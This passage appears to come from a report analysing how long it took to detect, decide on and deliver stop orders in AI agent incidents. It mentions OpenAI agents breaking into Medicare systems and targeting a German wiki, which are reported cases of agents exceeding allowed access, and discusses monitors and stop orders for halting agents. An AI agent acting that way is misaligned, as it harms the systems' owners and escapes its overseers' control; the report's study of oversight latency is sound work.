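| Medicare break-in to OpenAI's record of it | About 54 days | About 78,000 |

At the usual speed, with an order taking 0.15 seconds to reach D, the multiples would be 400 times larger.

These figures suggest that noticing and deciding took most of the time in the two agent incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have saved weeks by noticing the break-in sooner, even with a full day's delay in the stop order.

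The evidence is weaker for July 19 alone. None of the accounts includes a measurement of how long a stop order took to arrive or take effect. OpenAI's staff began stopping runs at 17:37 and blocked new ones at some point on July 20. Stopping everything may therefore have taken as long as the five and a half hours that passed before staff began.

The AWS outage only partly fits the conclusion, because network settings that arrived late caused the mistaken health-check results, which the engineers then took hours to correct. Delivering the settings sooner could have prevented those results, whereas faster messages would not have shown OpenAI what its agents were doing.

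Three cases can't establish how common long detection times are, especially since they became public because something went badly wrong. A company has little reason to publish a report when a monitor pauses an agent within seconds, or when a stop order arrives 20 seconds late and lets through 40 harmless calls. Public incidents therefore probably overstate the usual time to notice a problem, and many small delivery failures may go unreported.

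Many of the reported times also come from the companies involved, which sometimes do not give any. Fortune (2026) describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents targeted a German wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks, but OpenAI's statement did not say when the company learned of the activity. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was spent noticing the activity and how much was spent deciding what to do about it.

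Message delivery would take up more of the total time if decisions were quicker, as in the example system. OpenAI is working on software that ends an evaluation when paged staff don't respond within a short time. If this software sent a stop order one minute after an alert, three slow messages would account for half of the two minutes before the order arrived, compared with about 0.3% at the pace of July 19.
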